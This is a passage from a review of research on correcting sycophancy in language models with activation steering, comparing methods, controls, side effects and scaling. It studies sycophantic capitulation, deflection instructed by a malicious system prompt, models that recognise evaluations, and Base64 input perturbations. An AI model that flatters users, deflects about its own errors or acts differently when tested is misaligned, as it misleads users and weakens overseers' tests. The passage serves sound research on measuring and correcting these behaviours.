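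On seven of the 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides, on average 93% of the time. Buchan subtracted the model's average activations before agreeing from those before disagreeing, and added the resulting vector at layer 8. Agreement on the seven topics fell by 89%. But the model also agreed less with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. This agreement fell by 14% in one of Buchan's comparisons and 20% in another. A test that used only the claim that the Earth is flat would have missed this drop, because the model almost always rejected that claim even without steering.

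The model agreed with fewer true facts as steering strength increased. At α = 1, it agreed with 33% of the sycophantic items and 78% of the true facts. At α = 2, it agreed with 9% and 72%. A provider using this vector would have to decide how many denials of true statements to accept in return for less deference.

Buchan found that the model represents agreement with a user who is right differently from agreement with a user who is wrong, but that the steering vector overlaps equally with both. The way Buchan built the vector may partly explain this. It contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, whether the user is right or wrong, and it comes from an early layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction in the early layers of a different model. Vectors built from examples sorted by whether the user is right might do better, and Buchan does not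 claim that more refined methods would fail the same test.

### Role vectors and random vectors

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tests steering against the first behaviour, echoing a stated opinion. It compares a CAA vector, built from about 2,000 questions about sycophancy, with ready-made vectors for critical roles from the library behind the Assistant Axis. The role vectors were not designed to target sycophancy, although the researchers used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strengths.

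The test has 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two options, one of which matches it. The main measure is the sycophancy logit,

log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Qwen 3 32B started with an average logit of 3.00, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the user's view. The CAA vector lowered this by 1.97, to odds of about 2.8 to 1. The table gives the change in the logit and the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the user's answer.

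| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: logit | Gemma 2 27B: user's answer | Qwen 3 32B: logit | Qwen 3 32B: user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

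On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of CAA's reduction in the logit on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by how often the model chose the user's answer, they did as well as CAA on Gemma but achieved only about 62% of its reduction on Qwen. Much of the gap on Qwen comes from the judge vector, which weakened the model's preference for the user's view but seldom reversed it. Gemma's rates are hard to interpret because the model chose option A 93% of the time. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose A would match the user exactly half the time. Gemma started at 59.7%, which left little room for improvement.

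The last row of the table is a control that many steering studies lack. Any large push might disturb a model and weaken its preferences, whatever the direction. To measure this, the researchers added ten random vectors at the same strength as the role vectors. On Gemma these had very little effect, and all three roles were at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, random vectors lowered the logit by 0.76 on average and varied widely, so the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. CAA needs a separate comparison because it works by subtraction, and at its setting random vectors lowered the logit by 1.10, more than half of CAA's effect. Part of the apparent correction on Qwen may therefore be disturbance. However, the random vectors rarely changed Qwen's answers, which suggests that direction still matters.

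An engineer also cannot choose a vector by its name. "Scientist" and "contrarian" vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. Vectors for agreeable roles such as "peacekeeper" did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering along the Assistant Axis lowered Qwen's logit by 2.41, more than CAA did, but lowered Gemma's by only 0.375.

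To check that the steered models had not become contrary, the researchers gave Qwen 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. With the skeptic, judge or CAA vector, it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, its replies left three cases unresolved. An earlier keyword-based count had put CAA at 9 out of 16, well behind the skeptic at 13 and the judge at 14, but it had misclassified some correct replies. For example, it recorded a reply that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

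A perfect score on only eight claims is weak reassurance. If steering made the model deny 14% of true statements, as in Buchan's test, the model would still get eight out of eight about 30% of the time. The AI reviewer that graded the replies also knew which vector had produced each one. The researchers did not run this check on Gemma.

### Giving in to pushback

Where in the model one steers seems to matter a great deal for the second behaviour, dropping a correct answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, questions from TruthfulQA and then challenged each answer with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They define the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that become wrong after the challenge.

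The researchers compared three places to steer: the residual stream, which most steering methods use; the output of the MLP, the second step in each layer; and the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step. At each place, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate examples of giving in from examples of standing firm. They then used the probe's weights as a direction for steering the model away from giving in. They also tried random vectors and a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements.

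| Method | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: second answer correct | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random vectors in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Steering the MLP | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
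| Steering the heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

Steering a selected group of heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate on both models and clearly beat random vectors. Steering the residual stream was less effective. On Llama it lowered the rate by 7.5 points, while random vectors in the heads lowered it by 9. Probes on Gemma's residual stream had told the two kinds of example apart with up to 99.6% accuracy, so an engineer can find a direction that detects sycophancy almost perfectly and still be unable to correct it by steering there.

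Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering attention heads works better because heads carry information between tokens. The heads that best signalled sycophancy in Gemma attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user objects and the model begins to apologise. Steering them may keep the objection from outweighing the original answer.

A model that never changed its answers would also avoid giving in, but this would be a poor correction because users are sometimes right to object. Rough calculations from the published figures imply that the steered models still corrected some of their wrong first answers when challenged. Gemma corrected about 24% of them without steering and 39% with the heads steered, while Llama's share fell from 25% to 22%.

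Even when steering kept a model from abandoning a correct answer, the model often still grovelled. When a user doubted that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus, unsteered Gemma apologised and changed its correct answer. With the heads steered, it also apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me", but it then repeated the correct answer.

### Large reductions and other ways to get them

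Some of the largest reported reductions come from tests in which a model could lower its sycophancy score without becoming more truthful. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested five 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU in which one or two invented experts vouch for a wrong answer. Each model saw six versions of the prompt, which differed in order and wording, and each of the 30 combinations of model and prompt was tested on 855 items.

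The method first estimates how strongly each token pushed the model towards its answer. It then blanks out the five most influential tokens in prompts that produced a sycophantic answer, and takes the average difference between the activations with and without them. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations. In the most successful case, the share of the time that Llama 3 8B Instruct followed the experts fell from 96.1% to 25.1%.

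With four options, a model that guessed at random would also pick the experts' answer 25% of the time. So would a model that gave the same letter to every question, if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and spread its errors evenly would match the experts only about 13% of the time. At least nine of the 30 combinations finished between 24% and 26%, and none finished lower. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this convergence as a sign that the models have largely stopped deferring, but it could equally mean that the models' answers no longer depend on the question. Accuracy after steering would show which explanation is right, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the sycophancy rates. They also ran no random-vector control.

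Two details make the less favourable reading more likely. First, the paper defines the vector as pointing towards the influence of the blanked tokens, and the method adds it with a positive strength, which ought to make the model defer more. Second, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on 72 items drawn from the test itself. This rule favours any setting that breaks the link between the experts' claim and the answer.

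Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, do report honest and sycophantic answers separately. They wanted a control that works in both directions, because a model that has become too contrary needs a push back towards agreement. They collected 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest examples and found the 100 to 150 directions along which the differences within pairs vary most. Their method splits each activation h into an average μ, a part p that lies along those directions, and a remainder r, and then rescales the parts:

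h′ = μ + β²p + βr

At β = 1, nothing changes. At β = 1.2, the part along the chosen directions grows by 44% and the remainder by 20%. The formula doesn't identify any direction as honest, and Chen and colleagues say their evidence that raising β reduces sycophancy comes from experiment, not theory.

Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three sets of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. At its best setting, their method lowered the sycophancy rate by 15.4 points on average and raised the honesty rate by 13.5. CAA lowered sycophancy by 13.2 points but raised honesty by only 8.2. The methods differed more in predictability. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how consistently honesty rose with the setting, theirs scored 0.92 and CAA −0.12, so turning CAA up was about as likely to lower honesty as raise it. But they chose each method's best setting using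 the test results, so a provider should expect smaller gains on new questions.

One of the paper's CAA results works as an accidental control. On mathematics questions, Gemma 2 9B followed the user's wrong suggestion 57.1% of the time without steering. At the strongest setting, this fell to 18.6% whether the vector was added or subtracted. Since both directions had the same effect, the reduction can't have come from moving the model towards honesty.

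*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the flattery that ChatGPT's users complained about. The model reads a personal or ethical question and picks the better of two replies, one well reasoned and one that tells the user what they want to hear. Steering with a difference-in-means vector raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 66.7% to 75.8% on 45 held-out items, or about four more correct choices. That is too few to rule out luck. Even if steering had fixed four items and spoiled none, four changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way one time in eight.

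The remaining errors also differed in kind. Before steering, the model favoured an emotionally reassuring reply in about seven of its 15 errors and a hedged one, which avoids disagreeing by staying vague, in four. Afterwards, about two of 11 errors were emotional and seven were hedged. The vector seems to have made the model better at rejecting open flattery but worse at recognising the evasive kind, which users may also find harder to notice. However, the model itself sorted its errors into these types, and the numbers are very small.

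### A direction that vanished on new questions

All these methods assume the model's activations contain a usable signal of sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and found almost nothing. They asked trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways, from simple doubt to a claim of expertise. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When the first answer was wrong, the same challenges led them to correct it only about 13% of the time.

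Checking whether a reply contains the correct answer can undercount sycophancy. If the correct answer is Mars, a program that searches for it will mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. Aamir and Bin Adil had a language model judge each reply's final answer instead, which raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

They then took the activations just before the second answer and computed a difference-in-means direction between conversations in which the model gave in and conversations in which it held firm. They scored the direction by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. For example, if two cases of giving in have components of 3 and 1, and two cases of holding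 firm have components of 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction scored 0.81 on Qwen, but the score dropped to 0.53 under cross-validation. Each activation is a list of 1,536 numbers, and with so few examples, one can find a direction that separates almost any two groups. To guard against this, Aamir and Bin Adil set aside all the conversations about one question, built the direction from the rest, scored the ones they had set aside, and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single conversations would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.

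They added two further checks. In the shuffled-label test, they randomly shuffled the labels "gave in" and "held firm" within each question and repeated the whole analysis 20 times. Because the shuffled labels are meaningless, the resulting scores show what luck alone can produce, and a real signal should score well above them. The positive control tests whether the procedure can find a direction that certainly exists, in this case the difference between prompts with and without a challenge from the user. They also decided in advance that a usable direction would need a cross-validated score of at least 0.70. The table shows the results for the full data.

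| AUROC | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the conversations used to build the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Scored on held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Upper limit expected from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Positive control | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen's direction does barely better than chance, and Llama's does no better than chance. The positive control worked perfectly, so a fault in the procedure is unlikely to explain these results.

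Aamir and Bin Adil did not steer either model, because their plan called for steering only if a direction passed the 0.70 threshold. Their result doesn't show that steering fails, since steering along a direction might change the outcome even if that direction doesn't predict which conversations go wrong. The two models are also far smaller than any in the steering studies above except those of Genadi and colleagues, and the analysis covers only one direction at one position in the residual stream, so the signal might exist in larger models, in attention heads, or in a combination of directions. Genadi and colleagues' near-perfect probes don't directly contradict this result, because their examples include the model's second answer, which may already contain an apology or a retraction that the probe can detect.

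The null result weakens claims based on how well a direction separates the examples used to build it. A change in behaviour on held-out questions, beyond what random vectors produce, is much better evidence. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports such a change for Gemma and, less clearly, for Qwen. Genadi and colleagues include random controls for both of their models.

### Steering against prompting for sycophancy

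Few of these studies compare steering with a written instruction. Buchan, Nguyen and colleagues and *Playing Devil's Advocate* include no prompt for comparison. Pandey and colleagues wrote a corrective prompt for each of twelve models, but most of the prompts did not help. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 61.3%, and of the models that could follow the answer format, only Mixtral improved. They did not try a prompt on the Qwen model they steered, so their results show that a badly chosen instruction can lower accuracy, but not that steering works better than prompting.

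Genadi and colleagues made the fairest direct comparison. Steering attention heads produced a lower sycophancy rate than their system prompt in both models, by 6.3 percentage points on Gemma and 12.5 on Llama. But the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemma's first answers from 52.4% to 62.8% and Llama's from 51.8% to 58.5%, while steering left it about the same. As a result, Llama's second answers were almost equally accurate with the prompt (48.2%) and with steering (49.3%). On questions from MMLU, the prompt and steering reduced Llama's sycophancy rate about equally, to 58.3% and 58.8%. The prompt did not reduce Gemma's rate on any of the three question sets they tried.

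Chen and colleagues compared steering with a prompt containing worked examples of a model resisting pressure from a user. The examples lowered sycophancy by 13.4 points, about as much as CAA and only two points less than their own steering method. They also raised honesty by 11.7 points, more than CAA did. Adding more examples did not reliably strengthen the effect, so a provider that wants fine control would still prefer Chen and colleagues' method. Stickland and colleagues, in earlier tests on Llama 2 7B, also found that a steering vector reduced sycophancy more than a system prompt did.

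Steering therefore compares better with prompting on sycophancy than on the general benchmarks, where prompts easily beat simple vectors. When researchers choose the right place and strength, it can match or beat a plain instruction on models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The comparisons favour steering, however, because Genadi and colleagues searched over many combinations of heads and strengths but tried only one system prompt, and nobody has yet put the same effort into finding the best wording. The evidence also covers only sycophancy about wrong answers and stated opinions. None of these studies compares a vector with a prompt for reducing praise, the behaviour that made OpenAI withdraw its update.

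## Whether the correction holds on new inputs, in long conversations and in larger models

Most reductions in sycophancy reported so far are averages over questions much like the ones researchers used to build or tune the vector. A provider would apply the same vector to whatever people type, so a good average could hide harm to a sizeable minority of users. A setting that works in testing could also fail once a customer adds a system prompt or a conversation runs long.

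### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study how much a steering vector's effect varies between inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them about sycophancy, on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths (α) from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these differences against α, and its slope is the question's steerability. If the difference is −1 at α = −1, 1 at α = 0 and 3 at α = 1, the slope is 2. If the differences are instead 3, 2 and 1, the slope is −1, and the vector does the opposite of what the engineer wanted.

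Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half the questions had a negative slope. Part of this variation was due to the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced their examples so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, some vectors worked much better when the intended answer was B, and others when it was A. In many sets, most of the variation was not due to the answer format.

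Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the plain questions usually worked with the new prompts too, though somewhat less well on average. The rank correlation between results on the plain questions and results with the new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to carry over less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot, but this link was weak. The researchers see this as a problem because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

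In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of questions. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Changing the prompts used to extract the vectors made little difference to the results, even though the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences of individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. Suppose these two groups have average components of 1 and −1 along the vector. They hardly overlap if individual examples stray from their group's average by about 0.3, but they overlap heavily if examples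 stray by about 2, and an activation's component along the vector is then weak evidence of which behaviour it belongs to.

An engineer can calculate both properties before steering the model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation predict whether steering works across several model families, even after controlling for other likely explanations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the Llama 2 experiments, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour.

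*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures on individual prompts into four types. In the most common type, which makes up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation has a negative component along the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt, in which case a better vector would not help. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the model is so sensitive to small changes in its activations that steering has almost no consistent effect.

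Genadi and colleagues' attempt to steer Gemma's residual stream showed that a vector with good separation can still fail. Checking separation helps to discard poor vectors early, but the remaining ones still have to be tested.

### One strength for every condition

Researchers often tune the steering strength separately for each test, which a provider can't do for each user. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose one strength per method on separate calibration data and keep it fixed. They test CAA and three other ways of finding a vector on six models with 2 to 13 billion weights. The eight target behaviours include sycophancy, and all the questions are multiple-choice. A method has to pass three tests:

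- **Control:** steering raises the average probability of the intended answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, and raises accuracy by at least 5 points without too much variation between questions.
- **Ability:** accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** the intended answer keeps at least 80% of its probability in the worst of several changed conditions.

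One change adds a preamble saying that an AI governance body is evaluating the model. Others relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translate the questions into Chinese, or build the vector from only 5 to 15% of the examples. The most severe change encodes the question in Base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

Ding and colleagues report complete pass-or-fail results for refusal, using CAA and a classifier-based method called ITI on four models. All eight combinations failed the control test, though some came fairly close. For example, CAA raised the probability of refusal on Llama 2 7B from 0.65 to 0.77. CAA passed the ability test on every model, while ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

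That single pass is misleading, because CAA on Gemma passed only because its steered score was already close to chance. With two options, chance is a probability of about 0.5 for the intended answer. Gemma's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, which counts as a pass because it is 83% of the original. CAA on Llama 2 7B also ended up at about chance, but it failed because its score fell further, from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66% of the original.

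Encoding the questions in Base64 also brought every other refusal and hallucination result that Ding and colleagues highlight down to about 0.5. Models this small probably can't read Base64 reliably, so they were probably guessing with or without a vector. The main results don't include the unsteered models' scores on the encoded questions, which would show whether they were.

The milder changes are better evidence. On the hallucination questions, steering with CAA gave Llama 2 7B a probability of 0.78 for the intended answer. This fell to 0.67 with the governance preamble and to 0.72 with the new option labels. On the refusal questions, the same preamble raised the 13B Llama's score from 0.75 to 0.86. Some of these changes may come from the preamble's own effect on the model, and the tests are small. The accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per test, so a 5-point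 difference is only two or three questions. Still, a provider that has tuned a vector's strength with one system prompt can't assume that the same strength will suit a customer's prompt.

### Malicious system prompts

Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of whether a steered model can still write a sensible reply. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended replies from two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They simulated a fault with a malicious system prompt. In the honesty test, the model has made a serious mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the prompt tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about it. In the compassion test, the prompt makes the model cold towards a distressed user.

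They compared constant steering with two selective methods. Each selective method first finds a boundary m that separates good from bad examples along the steering direction. If a token's component c is at or above m, the method does nothing. If c is below m, one method, which can be called target steering, moves it to a fixed value well inside the good range. The other, mirror steering, changes it to

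c′ = c + 2α(m − c)

With m = 1 and α = 1, a component of 0.4 becomes 1.6, its mirror image across the boundary. Activation capping would have raised it only to the boundary, 1. Herbster and colleagues used an α of 3 or 4 for this method, and with α = 4 the same component becomes 5.2. The method changes only selected tokens, but it can change them by a large amount.

Another language model gave each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence (fluency, structure and grammar). The table shows the trait score, with the coherence score in brackets.

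| Test | Good prompt | Malicious prompt | Constant steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, Llama | 93 (95) | 24 (94) | 75 (89) | 77 (87) | 62 (89) |
| Honesty, Qwen | 94 (95) | 31 (94) | 80 (93) | 66 (92) | 54 (93) |
| Compassion, Llama | 81 (94) | 25 (88) | 78 (87) | 75 (91) | 71 (95) |
| Compassion, Qwen | 83 (95) | 20 (91) | 71 (95) | 77 (95) | 78 (95) |

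Steering restored most of the lost compassion but less of the lost honesty. Mirror steering recovered only 23 of the 63 honesty points that Qwen had lost. Coherence was never more than 8 points below its level with a good prompt, though Herbster and colleagues chose the settings partly for high coherence. Both selective methods restored more compassion than constant steering in Qwen, but less honesty in Qwen and less compassion in Llama. Their main advantages were that they usually did less damage to general abilities and caused less repetition in long conversations.

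Much of the effect came from steering the model while it read the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply's tokens, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42. A provider that steers only the reply, as the original form of CAA does, may get a much weaker correction against a hostile system prompt.

They also ran longer conversations with a simulated user, five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. All three methods kept the trait elevated throughout. Under constant steering for compassion, Llama's replies became less coherent and more repetitive, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. That share did not rise under mirror steering. Ten turns is still short compared with many real conversations, and Lu and colleagues observed persona drift in 15-turn ones.

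The honesty vector also worked in settings very different from the one it came from. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with mirror steering. In a text version of the game Among Us, two "impostors" win by lying to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with mirror steering. The 95% may partly reflect weaker play by the impostors, because target steering for honesty also lowered Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU by about 16 points. Mirror steering lowered it by about 3 points, so its 80% is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty.

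One of these experiments resembles OpenAI's situation in April 2025, when an update introduced a fault into the weights. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, and then steered it with the vector from the original model. Fine-tuning lowered honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to between 74.6% and 79.4%. Fine-tuning also raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, which steering reduced only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. So a vector made before a bad update can still work after it, but it mainly corrects the trait it represents and leaves much of the other damage. Herbster and colleagues leave sycophancy for future work.

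### The usable range of strengths

The 2026 essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that as models grow, the range of steering strengths that change a model's behaviour without making its text incoherent shrinks, and may disappear. Its main concern is safety tests. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and researchers use steering to suppress that recognition so that the models behave as they would in real use.

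The essay's experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models of several sizes give a false answer. The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The author steered each model at a range of strengths, asked what type of bird a caracara is, and counted the answers containing "owl". The author also asked five simple programming questions at each strength to measure how much ability the model had lost. Smaller models gave the false answer while they could still program, but the largest ones became incoherent before they gave it, so no strength worked. Two more questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, showed the same trend on the three smaller models.

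Two other studies found a similar decline. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to refusal on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is the largest effect at any layer and x is the number of weights in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study had only three models, so a close fit is no evidence that it holds for other sizes. Taken at face value, it doesn't predict that steering will stop working either, since nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion weights. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion weights on a combined score for success,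 coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of method and data, and the larger one in 2.

The essay's critics replied that it had tested only the simplest kind of steering, and that methods could improve along with the models. One suggested steering more layers. Another reported that a different method, based on the structure of the weights, showed no clear limit on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights. The author agreed that making a model state a specific falsehood is probably an unusually hard case, and suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly, which makes them harder to override. A correction for sycophancy usually has the opposite aim, to help the model keep to what it already represents as true. The author still worried that providers would have to keep finding better methods as models grew, rather than relying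 on one that lasts.

Steering still works on models with 27 to 70 billion weights. Herbster and colleagues restored most of the lost honesty in Llama 3.3 70B even with constant steering, and Lu and colleagues' capping reduced jailbreaks on models of similar size. In the summarization tests on models with up to 70 billion weights, larger models tolerated stronger steering before their text got worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the unintended effect of CAA vectors on jailbreaks grows with model size, so vectors still affect larger models. The critics' point about better methods has some support, since trained interventions usually did better than simple averages in Yang and colleagues' tests, though only on small models.

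The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay's title makes: simple vectors often become less effective as models grow, by an amount that depends on the task. None of these experiments used a frontier model.

### Recovery partway through a reply

McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes breaks off a steered reply and returns to the question. They asked the model to explain everyday subjects while steering it towards unrelated ones, such as body positions when the question was about probability. It restarted in 7.4% of replies and recovered in about half that many. Without steering, the models they tested never restarted in 7,892 attempts. Four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time, but they also differed in design and training, so size may not be the reason.

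McKenzie and colleagues then tested what triggers a restart. They gave the openings of derailed replies to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% in matching runs with steering. The off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, without the model detecting the steering vector. The unsteered model's restarts also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about half under steering.

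The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. On a separate scale for relevance, steered text scored 8.7 with no help, 30.4 when the model continued from a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 when it had written its own correction. Having sensible text to continue from explains about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rest.

These results are fairly reassuring for a correction to sycophancy. A candid reply looks less like a mistake than a digression about body positions does, so the model should be less likely to start again. The risk would be greater if steering made replies so blunt that they clashed with a system prompt asking for warmth. Prompts can also make recovery more common. Llama's recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when it was instructed to stop and get back on track after going off topic. McKenzie and colleagues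 did not test steering for honesty or safety.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their training often teaches them to correct earlier steps. That gives them more chances to undo a vector's effect, though it could also let a good correction influence the reasoning from the start. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared difference-in-means steering with a new method, FPCG, on four such models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The effect of difference-in-means steering varied greatly by model and behaviour. On gpt-oss-20b, it had a stronger effect than FPCG on three of six behaviours, but almost completely broke the model's output on the other three, which included refusal. On QwQ-32B, it usually had the stronger effect, but did not work at all for survival instinct. FPCG still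 worked where difference-in-means steering failed, so the models could be steered in those cases too.

There is even less evidence on agents, which take a series of actions and use tools. The Among Us experiment shows that a vector can change behaviour over many turns of a game with other models. In the earlier tests on a 35-billion-weight model with tools, steering changed how often the model acted or asked its user for help. But none of these studies measures sycophancy in an agent, such as whether a coding agent warns its user that a plan will fail before carrying it out.

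## Effects on fluency, knowledge and reasoning

A vector that reliably reduces sycophancy is still a poor correction if it also degrades the model's writing or knowledge. Some damage is likely, because pushing an activation along one concept's direction also moves it along others. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent far more concepts than that, so the directions must overlap. Anthropic has extracted millions of features from a single model.

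Steering a model towards one concept can also move it towards another if their vectors overlap. For example, if candour is the unit vector u = (1, 0) and coldness is the unit vector w = (0.3, 0.954), their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding 5u to an activation then also moves it 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units towards coldness. An engineer can remove this overlap by subtracting 0.3w from u, but only after thinking to check for coldness. The engineer cannot do this for every concept if the concept vectors span the whole space, because only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them.

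Strong steering also damages the text more generally, because it moves activations outside the range that later layers handled in training. This general damage occurs mostly at high strengths, unlike the changes to a particular trait that overlap between directions can cause at any strength.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found both kinds of damage in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers chose 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20, in units specific to the paper. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, but outside that range its accuracy fell sharply. The usable range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

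Side effects appeared inside that range too. One feature is active in discussions of gender bias, and raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic points out that researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, and these may be a poor guide to the effect of turning it up.

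Goyal and Daumé distinguish general specificity, which means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, from control specificity, which means preserving properties related to the target. A knowledge test misses the latter. Steering on gender bias passed the test of general specificity but failed the test of control specificity.

One feature did look like a usable correction. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. But a lower bias score can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models, which are the kind providers deploy. Prompts may have similar problems, since their side effects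 were about as broad as those of steering in Anthropic's preliminary tests.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

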